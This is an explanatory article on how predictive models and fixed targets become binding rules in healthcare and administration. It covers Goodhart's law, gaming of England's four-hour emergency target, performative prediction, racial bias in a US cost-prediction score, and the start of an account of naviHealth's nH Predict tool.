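# Fixed targets on predictive models: how forecasts become binding rules in healthcare and public administration

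## How a forecast becomes a rule

Predictive models inform many decisions in healthcare and public administration by estimating, for example, how long a patient will need care, what a disabled person's support will cost, or whether a jobseeker will find work. Staff can treat such an estimate as one piece of information among others, but it becomes a rule if their employer holds them to it.

Suppose a woman of 81 enters a nursing home after a hip operation. A model compares her age, diagnosis and mobility with the records of earlier patients and predicts that she will stay 17 days. This prediction, or forecast, is an estimate of an unknown outcome for one case. If the model is calibrated, patients with the same prediction stay 17 days on average, though some go home after 9 and others after 30. Her insurer might pay for a nursing home only when the predicted stay is at least 14 days, and send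 everyone else home with a visiting nurse. Fourteen days is then a cut-off, a fixed score at which how a case is handled changes. The insurer might instead tell its case managers to keep stays close to the predicted lengths (within 1% in a real case discussed later). Seventeen days is then a target, a result that staff must reach or are rewarded for reaching.

An audit of the model's accuracy would not show whether the insurer was using it to inform its staff, sort its patients or discipline its case managers, because the model is the same in each case.

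### From information to obligation

Organisations seldom announce that a forecast is now a rule. It usually hardens by stages, and each of them looks like a modest administrative change:

1. Staff see the forecast beside the rest of the file and may ignore it.
2. The software enters 17 days as the planned stay, and the plan stands unless somebody changes it.
3. Anyone who changes it must give a reason.
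4. The organisation counts the changes made by each employee.
5. The count affects pay, or whether the employee keeps the job.

A decision that departs from what the score or cut-off recommends is an override. The forecast starts to bind when an override needs a justification, because disagreeing then takes more work than agreeing. The default already influenced employees, especially those in a hurry, but a case manager who thought 20 days more likely could just type 20. Requiring a justification first discourages overrides where the disagreement is small or uncertain. If the case manager has to write a page defending 20, she will do it when she is sure and the gap is large, but when she only suspects that the patient needs a few more days, she will probably leave the default of 17 days.

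A supervisor who reads a count of overrides, instead of a single justification, asks whether the employee overrides too often rather than whether one override was right for that patient. The employee cannot answer that concern with facts about a single patient. Counting therefore discourages case-specific judgment, a decision that uses facts about the individual which the model does not contain, such as that the patient's husband cannot lift her or that her stairs have no rail. Once the count affects the case manager's pay, she has a reason to accept the forecast of 17 days even when she is confident it is wrong.

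Asking for reasons can still be useful, because a written reason gives a reviewer something to check. An organisation can collect reasons without ranking its staff by how many they write.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known account of what goes wrong comes from monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked fairly stable, and the Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending. Goodhart (1997) recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?* that the equation broke down within a couple of years. Banks, newly free to compete, offered much better interest on deposits, and the broad money supply grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Similar equations became unreliable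 in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the central bank's preferred measure of money.

Goodhart proposed his "law" as a joke in a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984). It said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". In a 2015 encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, he calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, a worked-out economic argument that people change their behaviour when the policy governing them changes. But he thinks his law is broader in one respect, because it also covers the behaviour of authorities, who want to show that people are meeting their targets and may ignore manipulation they notice.

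Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularities are genuine but depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. For the woman in the nursing home, the relevant institution is the old practice of sending patients home when clinicians judged them ready, which produced the data the model learned from. If staff now send patients home on day 17 because the forecast was 17, the records will increasingly match the forecasts, while the length of a stay will carry less information about recovery. The failure of Goodhart's money equation was easy to see, but a forecast that staff can make true can fail while its measured accuracy improves.

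People can also manipulate a model's inputs. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, analyse what happens when statisticians fit a model to honest data and applicants then alter their own characteristics, at some cost, to exploit it.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's conference. It circulated as Campbell (1976), *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, and is usually cited in its 1979 journal version. Campbell argued that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. This adds two points to Goodhart's claim. The effect grows with the weight people place on the number, and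 it damages the underlying activity, such as teaching, policing or nursing, as well as the statistic.

The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her article, *‘Improving ratings’*, applied the idea to any measure, not only to statistical relationships or central banking. Her shorter sentence drops Goodhart's "tend to", which makes a tendency read like a certainty. Many readers know only this form, and Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, quote it as Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, split the law into distinct mechanisms, some of which don't require anyone to cheat.

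It does not follow from any of these statements that a target does more harm than good. A number can become useless as a measure while the pressure behind it still pushes people in a helpful direction. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, gives this a simple geometry. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters, and Braganza draws the proxy and the real goal as two arrows with an angle between them. The information that the proxy carries about the goal is the cosine of that angle:

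*i* = cos(angle)

When the angle between the proxy and the goal is 0°, the two coincide. Between 0° and 90°, people who care only about the proxy still do some good. At 90° their effort is wasted, and beyond 90° it does harm. Where a given target falls must be determined case by case.

### Why organisations want fixed rules

The usual alternative to a fixed rule is discretion, which has problems too. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make public policy, because they decide individual cases with wide latitude and little supervision. With too many cases and too little time, they cope by developing routines and rough private categories of client, which differ from one worker to the next. A case manager with discretion can take a missing stair rail into account, but she can also favor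 the patients she likes.

A fixed rule answers several complaints about case-by-case judgment. Two patients with the same condition get the same number of days even if their case managers differ in temperament. The organisation can estimate what it will spend. An outsider can check whether staff followed the rule, which is very hard to do with a judgment, and an official asked for a favour by a cousin or local politician can point to the rule and refuse. A head office cannot read ten thousand case files, but it can compare ten thousand numbers. *Goodhart as epistemologist*, an essay on Goodhart's law, makes a similar point about school grades, which institutions can pass to one another in a way that they cannot pass on a teacher's full knowledge of a pupil.

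Staff may want fixed targets too. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) observe that many public managers had worked in a "double bind", with objectives so conflicting and half-stated that they failed whatever they did. A published target at least told them what would count as success. Similarly, the economist John Kay (1998), discussing university inspections that checked whether lectures had met their stated objectives, remarked in *Shame and kudos are the spur* that a lecture without objectives is unlikely to achieve any. In the same article, he also warned that if a government counts patients who wait more than a year, many people will wait eleven months.

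In a 2002 article on Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers moved discretion from officials to the people who design the system and translate the law into code. In a "street-level" bureaucracy, an official decides the case. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, the official fills in screens that structure the decision, and in a "system-level" bureaucracy, software decides routine cases without an official. The insurer's 14-day cut-off is an example of the designers' discretion. Whoever chose 14 days over 12 or 16 settled thousands of cases without meeting the people involved.

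### The four-hour limit in English emergency departments

A target can become a binding rule without any prediction behind it. In 2000 the British government announced that patients in English emergency departments should wait no more than four hours. By the end of 2004, every public hospital had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of these patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the required share to 95% in November 2010.

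From 2001 the Department of Health published "star ratings" that reduced each health organisation's results on about 50 kinds of target to a single score, and managers of badly rated hospitals risked dismissal. In 2011/12 a hospital that missed the 95% target in a given week was also fined about $300 for every patient who waited more than four hours, when the average payment for treating an emergency patient was $140. Hospitals responded with software that tracked each patient's wait and changed the colour of the screen as the limit approached, and many employed someone to watch the clock and prompt the doctors. The penalties therefore came before the display of information, the reverse of the usual order for a forecast.

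Reported waits in emergency departments fell quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours there; between April and June 2004, 5.3% did, although more people were coming. Bevan and Hood also compare England with the rest of the United Kingdom, where governments set targets without star ratings or comparable sanctions. They compare waits for planned hospital admissions, which in England came under the same regime as emergency waits. In March 2003, records showed virtually no patients in England waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

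They then document five kinds of gaming in emergency departments. Patient departures peaked at the four-hour mark. For the period when the government measured performance, hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled scheduled operations. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them within four hours, which tied up vehicles that other people needed. To satisfy a separate rule that emergency patients must have a bed within 12 hours of admission, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

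Some of these practices count more heavily against the target than others. A peak at four hours is bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a cut-off, and hurried but genuine treatment would produce it as readily as false records. Extra staff treat real patients, even if they leave when the measuring stops. The ambulance queue is clearly evasion, because the patient waits just as long but the clock has not started.

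In 2002/03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of their patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a national survey said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. The gap is large, but the survey figure also rose, which suggests that part of the improvement was real.

The worst harm in the study occurred in care that no target covered. One hospital met its limit for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Nobody could say how common such practices were, because the government did not systematically audit the data. In the evidence Bevan and Hood gathered from scattered inquiries, the share of organisations that gamed their figures ranged from 7% to 33%.

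Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied what happened to the patients. They could not compare departments with and without the target, because it applied to the whole country, or compare waits before and after it, because there were no systematic waiting times from before 2004. The 2019 version of the paper describes how they used the bunching as evidence instead. Their data covered 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval and fitted a smooth curve to the intervals before 180 minutes and after 400 minutes, where they assumed the target had no effect. They then extended the curve across the gap. The difference between the curve and the real counts gave the number of patients who left within four hours because of the target and would otherwise have left later.

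Those patients complicate any comparison of death rates. People who would otherwise have stayed five hours tend to be sicker, so their arrival in the under-four-hours group raises its death rate even if the target changes nothing about their treatment. The economists therefore calculated the rate that this mixing alone would produce and subtracted it:

effect of the target = observed rate − [*ρ* × *a* + (1 − *ρ*) × *b*]

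Here *ρ* is the share of the group who would have left before four hours anyway, *a* is their expected death rate without the target, and *b* is the expected death rate for the patients the target moved forward.

The target shortened waits by 21 minutes on average for patients in the affected range, and by 59 minutes for those whose waits it brought within the limit. Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, but after a year the reduction was about 3%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients. The chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, about 12% of its expected level. The extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or in nights spent in hospital, so many of them look like a way to meet the target. They still cost money, and total spending per patient rose by about 5%. If the survival benefit lasts only one year, the target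 costs $43,000 per year of life saved, slightly above the range that British health authorities normally accept.

The calculation is valid only if staff did not pick healthier patients to hurry through. Gruber and colleagues tested this by comparing traits that treatment cannot change. The patients who were hurried through matched the others in age and in how often they came by ambulance. Their medical histories were slightly worse, which would make the method understate the lives saved. Gruber and colleagues also checked the final digits of recorded times for signs of falsification and judged that fewer than 1% of records were miscoded, though this is weak evidence about the earlier years that Bevan and Hood studied.

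Two patterns suggest that fewer people died because treatment was faster. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, the more severe conditions had larger cuts in waiting and larger falls in mortality, but no larger rise in admissions. When wards were crowded, the target produced fewer extra admissions but about the same fall in mortality. In a summary for VoxEU, the economists acknowledge that this part of the evidence is not causal, but later English research is consistent with it. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* reports one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours.

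The result is an estimate of what would happen if the four-hour incentive disappeared while staffing, software and funding stayed the same, not a comparison with the hospitals of 2003. It also covers only emergency patients. It does not count any harm to people whose operations a hospital cancelled to free up staff, or who waited at home for an ambulance that was queuing outside a hospital.

Even so, the gaming and the saved lives are compatible. A shorter wait is good for almost anyone with an urgent condition, so staff who cared only about the clock would still have helped many patients. In Braganza's terms, the angle was well below 90°. By contrast, neither a shorter nor a longer nursing-home stay is better for everyone. The woman with the 17-day forecast could be worse off leaving on either day 12 or day 25, and pressure to leave on day 17 helps her only if that day is right for her.

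## What a cut-off or target does to a prediction, in numbers

### Four varieties of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four varieties of Goodhart's law, and a public agency could run into any of them:

- Regressional: choosing the cases with the highest measured values also chooses the cases with the largest upward errors. An agency gives extra home help to the hundred people with the highest assessed need, and at the next assessment their average score falls although nobody has recovered.
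- Extremal: the measure takes values outside the range in which anyone observed its link to the goal. A model fitted to nursing-home stays of 5 to 40 days sets the budget for a patient on a ventilator.
- Causal: the organisation changes the measure by a route that bypasses the goal. An employment office notices that jobseekers who attend more interviews find work sooner, so it makes everybody attend two a week.
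- Adversarial: somebody with a different aim learns how the measure works and adjusts to it. A care provider whose fee depends on a severity score starts recording more symptoms.

Selecting by score is enough to cause regressional and extremal failures. In a causal failure, the organisation's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as when it sends the 81-year-old woman home on day 17 because the forecast was 17 days. The English hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances are an example of adversarial failure.

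*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of decision-making, describes regressional failures as the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows the size of the errors can adjust for them. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the measure and the goal changes sharply once the measure moves outside its usual range.

### Errors at the top of a ranking

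The regressional correction is a short calculation. Let *G* be the goal, such as a person's real need for care, and *M* the measure, such as points on an assessment, both counted from the population average. Suppose that *M* is *G* plus noise *N* that is independent of *G*. If *G* and *N* are both normal (the bell curve) with mean zero, the expected need of a person who scores *m* is

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(*N*))

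where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in need. If need has a standard deviation of 8 points and the noise 6, the fraction is 64/(64 + 36) = 0.64. Somebody who scores 20 points above average then has an expected need only 12.8 points above average. The same shrinkage applies below the average, so a budget that follows the raw score gives too much to the highest scorers and too little to the lowest.

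A higher score still means a higher expected need, so an agency that only wants to find the neediest hundred people can keep choosing the hundred with the highest scores. But an agency that wants to help people whose expected need is at least 10 points above average has to set its cut-off at 15.6 points.

This fairly reassuring result depends on the bell curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) kept the error independent but varied the tail of its distribution, meaning how often extreme errors occur. When the goal and the errors are both normal, the correlation between the goal and the measure among the top-scoring cases shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. For a goal with an upper limit, they found that with exponential errors, which have a thicker tail, the expected goal stops rising at some point and further pressure on the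 measure is useless. With power-law errors, where huge values are much more common, the expected goal rises and then falls, so further pressure is harmful.

The stricter the cut-off for high-cost patients, the larger the share of billing errors among those it selects. Suppose that a misplaced decimal point makes one billing record in a thousand show ten or a hundred times the true cost. These records hardly matter among the most expensive half of patients, but the most expensive 0.1% may consist largely of them.

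How strict a cut-off can safely be depends heavily on how the measure's errors are distributed. If the errors have a thick tail and the measure's overall correlation with the goal is 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to select no more strictly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Under their corresponding rule for normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 is enough to select one case in about 50 billion.

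"Harmful" here means worse than milder selection. In the power-law case the expected goal falls back to the population average, so the strictest selection does about as well as choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang got a result worse than chance only by letting the errors depend on the goal, with the most extreme errors in the worst cases. If the goal has a thicker tail than the errors, the top scores remain an excellent guide. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the independence assumption and found that the goal still rises with the measure when the errors are normal and correlated with the goal, provided the goal varies more than the errors do. So an agency needs to know what its largest errors look like, which an overall accuracy figure does not show.

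### Reports from people with a stake

People who know the cut-off can also cause errors. Suppose a training provider reports each jobseeker's chance of completing a course. The agency pays the provider for accurate reports, but it also funds a place if the reported chance is high enough. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) prove for a general model of this kind that the approval rule that sorts people best also makes honest reporting unprofitable in some cases. They also show that the agency can allow for the distortion.

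Suppose the agency wants to fund everyone with at least a 60% chance. The penalty for inaccuracy is the squared gap between the reported chance and the true one, and a funded place is worth 0.04 to the provider on the same scale. The provider will then overstate a chance by up to 20 percentage points to win a place, because 0.2² = 0.04. If the agency sets the cut-off at 80%, the provider reports 80% for everybody whose true chance is between 60% and 80%, and reports honestly for everybody else. The reports are no longer calibrated, and many of them are exactly 80%, but the agency still funds the people it meant to fund. This works only if the agency knows what a place is worth to the provider, and if providers value places differently, no single cut-off is right for all of them.

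Adjusting the bar in this way cannot protect things that the score leaves out. Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024) studied hospital ratings in *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization* and proved that, in general, no single number can guarantee that a hospital which raises its score also improves on every underlying measure. A rating agency can publish just one of two death rates if they always rise and fall together, but it has to publish both if hospitals can lower pneumonia deaths by overusing antibiotics.

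### When an override helps

Staff judgment contains errors as well, so whether an override improves on the model depends on whose errors are larger. Suppose that a patient's need, in days, is

need = prediction + *s* + *u*

Here *s* is the effect of facts that staff can see and the model does not contain, such as stairs without a rail, and *u* is the effect of events that nobody can foresee, such as an infection in the second week. Both average zero. Staff do not see *s* perfectly but read it with an error *b*, so their own estimate is the prediction plus *s* plus *b*. Assume that *u* is unrelated to *s* and *b*. The mean squared errors are then

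following the model: var(*s*) + var(*u*)

using staff judgment: E[*b*²] + var(*u*)

The unforeseeable part appears in both lines, so it cancels. Judgment is more accurate only if var(*s*) is greater than E[*b*²], which means staff must gain more accuracy from information the model lacks than they lose by misreading it.

Suppose the standard deviations of *s* and *u* are 5 and 6 days, and staff typically misread *s* by 3 days. The typical error (root mean squared error) is √(25 + 36) = 7.8 days for the model and √(9 + 36) = 6.7 days for staff. If staff misread *s* by 6 days, their error rises to √(36 + 36) = 8.5 days, and the organisation would do better to hold them to the prediction. Consistent bias also adds to their error. A case manager whose readings scatter by 3 days but who adds 4 days out of sympathy has E[*b*²] = 9 + 16 = 25, and so does no better than the model.

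The two options compared so far, following staff completely and ignoring them, are both usually wasteful. A staff reading of *s* is also noisy, so the regressional correction applies to it too. If staff typically misread *s* by 6 days, with no consistent lean and no relation to *s*, the best weight on the reading is 25/(25 + 36) = 0.41. A case manager who thinks the patient needs 10 extra days should therefore add about 4. Weighting readings this way lowers the typical error to 7.1 days, which is better than the model alone, even though full overrides by the same staff made predictions worse.

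The value of overrides also depends on whether the facts missing from the model are many and small or few and large. Suppose the model has missed nothing about 96% of patients, while half of the other 4% need 25 days more than predicted and half need 25 days less. The standard deviation of *s* is still 5. Staff who misread by 6 days and act on every reading still have a typical error of 8.5 days. If they override only when their reading is more than 15 days from the prediction, the typical error falls to 6.5 days. Requiring staff to justify overrides in writing could therefore improve decisions by discouraging small overrides, while a ban would lose this benefit because it would also prevent the large ones.

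In all these figures, a day too few counts as just as bad as a day too many. If sending a frail patient home early does more harm than keeping her too long, the organisation should accept some extra error towards longer stays. Some of the evidence on how well real staff read *s* comes from courts and child-protection agencies.

### A model retrained on stays it has cut short

Organisations often retrain their models on newer records, which may by then reflect the models' own use. In a hypothetical example, a large group of patients have the same model inputs and so get the same predicted length of stay. The stays they actually need are normally distributed, with a mean of 17 days and a standard deviation of 8. Staff send each patient home when the patient is ready or on the predicted day, whichever comes first, so no recorded stay is longer than the prediction. Analysts then retrain the model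 on these recorded stays alone, and its new prediction is their average.

For a limit of *c* days the average recorded stay is

*c* − 8 × [φ(*z*) + *z* × Φ(*z*)], with *z* = (*c* − 17)/8

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and Φ the area under it to the left of *z*. In the first round *z* is 0 and the formula gives 17 − 8 × 0.399 = 13.8 days. Staff now enforce 13.8, and so on:

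| Round | Prediction, used as the limit (days) | Patients sent home too early | Average recorded stay (days) | Typical gap between prediction and recorded stay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 50% | 13.8 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 66% | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 74% | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 79% | 9.7 | 2.7 |

Before anyone enforced the prediction, the typical gap was 8 days. A manager who looked only at the last column would think the model was improving with every round, even though the patients' needs never changed.

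The example assumes that nobody overrides or appeals, and that analysts treat a shortened stay as if the patient had finished recovering. A bell curve with these values also implies that about 2% of patients need a stay of less than zero days, so the sequence is not suitable for many rounds. With real stays, repeated rounds would lower the predictions towards the shortest stay in the group.

Small changes in the assumptions greatly alter the result. If staff also kept early recoverers until day 17, every recorded stay would be 17 days and the prediction would stay at 17 days. It would appear perfectly accurate even though almost every patient would leave on the wrong day. If the limit applied to only half the patients in the training data, perhaps because the others had a different insurer, the predictions would settle at about 14.8 days.

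*Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a paper on decisions to stop treatment, suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, which resembles the half-and-half case. Discounting only the shortened stays would not help here, because the early recoveries under the rule would still pull the average down and the prediction would again settle at about 14.8 days. The prediction would stay at 17 days if analysts trained the model only on the other insurer's patients, whom the rule does not cover, but this is impossible where the rule covers everyone. Analysts could also enter a shortened stay as "at least 17 days" and use the standard methods for incomplete durations, if somebody recorded why each patient left.

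### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is about. Their example is a bank that expects an applicant to default, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely. In the ordinary theory of prediction, a model with settings θ faces a fixed population. Here each choice of θ produces its own population, *D*(θ), and the model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

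PR(θ) = average of loss(*Z*; θ) over cases *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced would return the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ. Their example can be recast as two equally large groups of jobseekers, in which 70% of one group and 30% of the other would find work without any model. Suppose predictions influence employers slightly, so that a prediction of 80%, which is 30 points above an even chance, adds 3 points to the real chance, and predictions below 50% reduce it in the same way. Retraining then leads to a stable model that predicts 72.2% and 27.8%, which match the real chances. The model with the lowest squared error, however, predicts 75% and 25%, while the real chances become 72.5% and 27.5%.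 Its error is lower even though its predictions are exaggerated, because they push the real chances further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Under this optimal model, the weaker group's chance of finding work is 27.5%, compared with 30% without any model.

Accuracy is therefore the wrong thing to optimise if the purpose is to help people, since a doctor who prevents a predicted illness makes the prediction false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between trying to predict accurately and trying to influence events, and notes that a timely prediction of illness is often meant to prevent the illness.

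Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Otherwise it can fail to converge. The nursing-home example illustrates the second condition. At a limit of 17 days, lowering the limit by one day shortens the average recorded stay by half a day, because it affects half the patients. At 10.7 days, the same cut shortens the average by about 0.8 of a day, and the response approaches a full day as the limit falls, so the predictions do not settle. When half the patients are outside the rule, the response cannot exceed half a day, and the predictions settle.

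In this example, only the outcomes respond, while the patients' ages and diagnoses stay the same. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) calls this outcome performativity, the established term. In the case Hennessy and Goodhart analysed, applicants instead alter the inputs by changing their own characteristics to exploit a model.

### Accurate models that harm patients

A cut-off can cause harm even if the model is never retrained. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and restricts the therapy to patients with a good forecast, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing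 tumours respond better to radiation, so the cut-off takes the therapy away from the patients it was helping.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two groups are equally large and that with radiotherapy 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survive six months. Without radiotherapy, only 25% of the fast-growing group survive that long. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. An audit would find an AUC of 0.60 before the policy and 0.68 afterwards. The model ranks patients better after the policy because more of those it ranked low have died.

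Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under ordinary conditions, with one yes-or-no characteristic, an old policy of treating everybody or nobody, and a new policy that depends on the characteristic. They also describe the reverse error. If a model leads doctors to treat high-risk patients successfully, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that trusted the AUC might then withdraw a policy that was saving lives.

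Calibration is more informative, but still limited. In the invented example, the model still predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours when the true figure is now 25%, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. It would show a similar discrepancy if the policy had raised survival to 55%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if an unchanged model is calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect on the outcome. Retraining the model would remove the discrepancy, because the refitted model would correctly predict 25%.

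A cut-off can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If patients who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below that line, hospitals stop offering them ECMO and their survival may get worse. The machine may improve enough to save some of them, but hospitals won't find out, because nobody in the group receives it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that knowledge is lost even when the prediction was correct. If a patient would have died even with treatment, withdrawing it does not change the outcome, but doctors still cannot learn from the death whether the treatment would have worked.

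For these reasons, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing the policy instead of the prediction. In their preferred design, researchers randomly choose which caregivers may use the model, then compare outcomes between the two groups of patients. This would detect the harm in the radiotherapy example, which comparing forecasts with outcomes could miss.

### A cost score joined to a cut-off

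The best-known real example of a flawed proxy with a cut-off comes from American programmes that give extra nurses and appointments to patients with complex needs. Health systems use commercial software to choose the patients, and the industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analyses the scores, inputs and outcomes of one widely used product at a large academic hospital, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

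The software did not use race. It used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. Primary care doctors were asked to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th percentile.

The score was a well-calibrated forecast of cost for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, an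 accurate forecast of cost reproduced that gap in spending. All of these patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, the demands of work, discrimination by doctors and distrust of them.

This error lowers one group's scores, so the shrinkage formula, which assumes independent noise, cannot correct it. A high cut-off increases the relative effect on admissions. Suppose two groups have identical needs, but one group's scores are lower by 0.3 of a standard deviation. A cut-off at the middle that admits 50% of the favoured group admits 38% of the other. A cut-off near the top that admits 3% of the favoured group admits 1.5% of the other, half as many.

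To estimate the effect at the hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure assumes perfect knowledge of how ill each patient will turn out to be, which no forecast can provide.

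A more practical test was to train new models on the same kind of data and change only the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. The results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each new score were:

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
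| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The illness label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, although the group it selected accounted for less of the spending that the programme was partly meant to reduce. But a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have found any of the three labels reasonable.

Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised that share to 26.9%. The doctors could see their patients' records, which contained much of the information the score lacked, though administrative rules also affected who enrolled.

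Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested the label on existing records, and the 2019 article presented a new version of the product as a goal.

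The study also prompted the heads of New York's financial services and health departments to write to UnitedHealth about its Impact Pro software, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They called the discriminatory results unlawful, whether intended or not, and told the company to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. Neither the letter nor the 84% result shows how many more Black patients have since entered a programme.

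## Nursing-home stays held to within 1% of the predicted length

The 81-year-old woman with the 17-day forecast is invented, but a company called naviHealth makes forecasts like hers for real patients. It manages nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The government pays these plans a fixed sum for each member, so a plan keeps more of that sum when its members spend fewer days in nursing homes. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. NaviHealth also worked for Humana and many regional insurers, and by 2023 the plans it served covered more than 15 million people. UnitedHealth renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth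 to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

Most of what outsiders know about naviHealth's use of forecasts comes from four articles by Ross and Herman (2023) in the health news outlet STAT. The reporters obtained internal documents and interviewed a handful of current and former employees, nearly all of them anonymous. The documents are the stronger evidence, since people who agree to talk to reporters about an employer are seldom typical of its staff. The fullest source for the company's side is UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which it filed with sworn statements from its managers in a lawsuit brought by patients.

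### How nH Predict works

To use NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, a case manager enters a patient's main diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation. The case manager then uses drop-down menus to answer questions about daily life, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon, whether he can read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needs to get to the toilet. The software bases its forecast on similar people in a database of about 6 million past patients and produces a report of about six pages within minutes.

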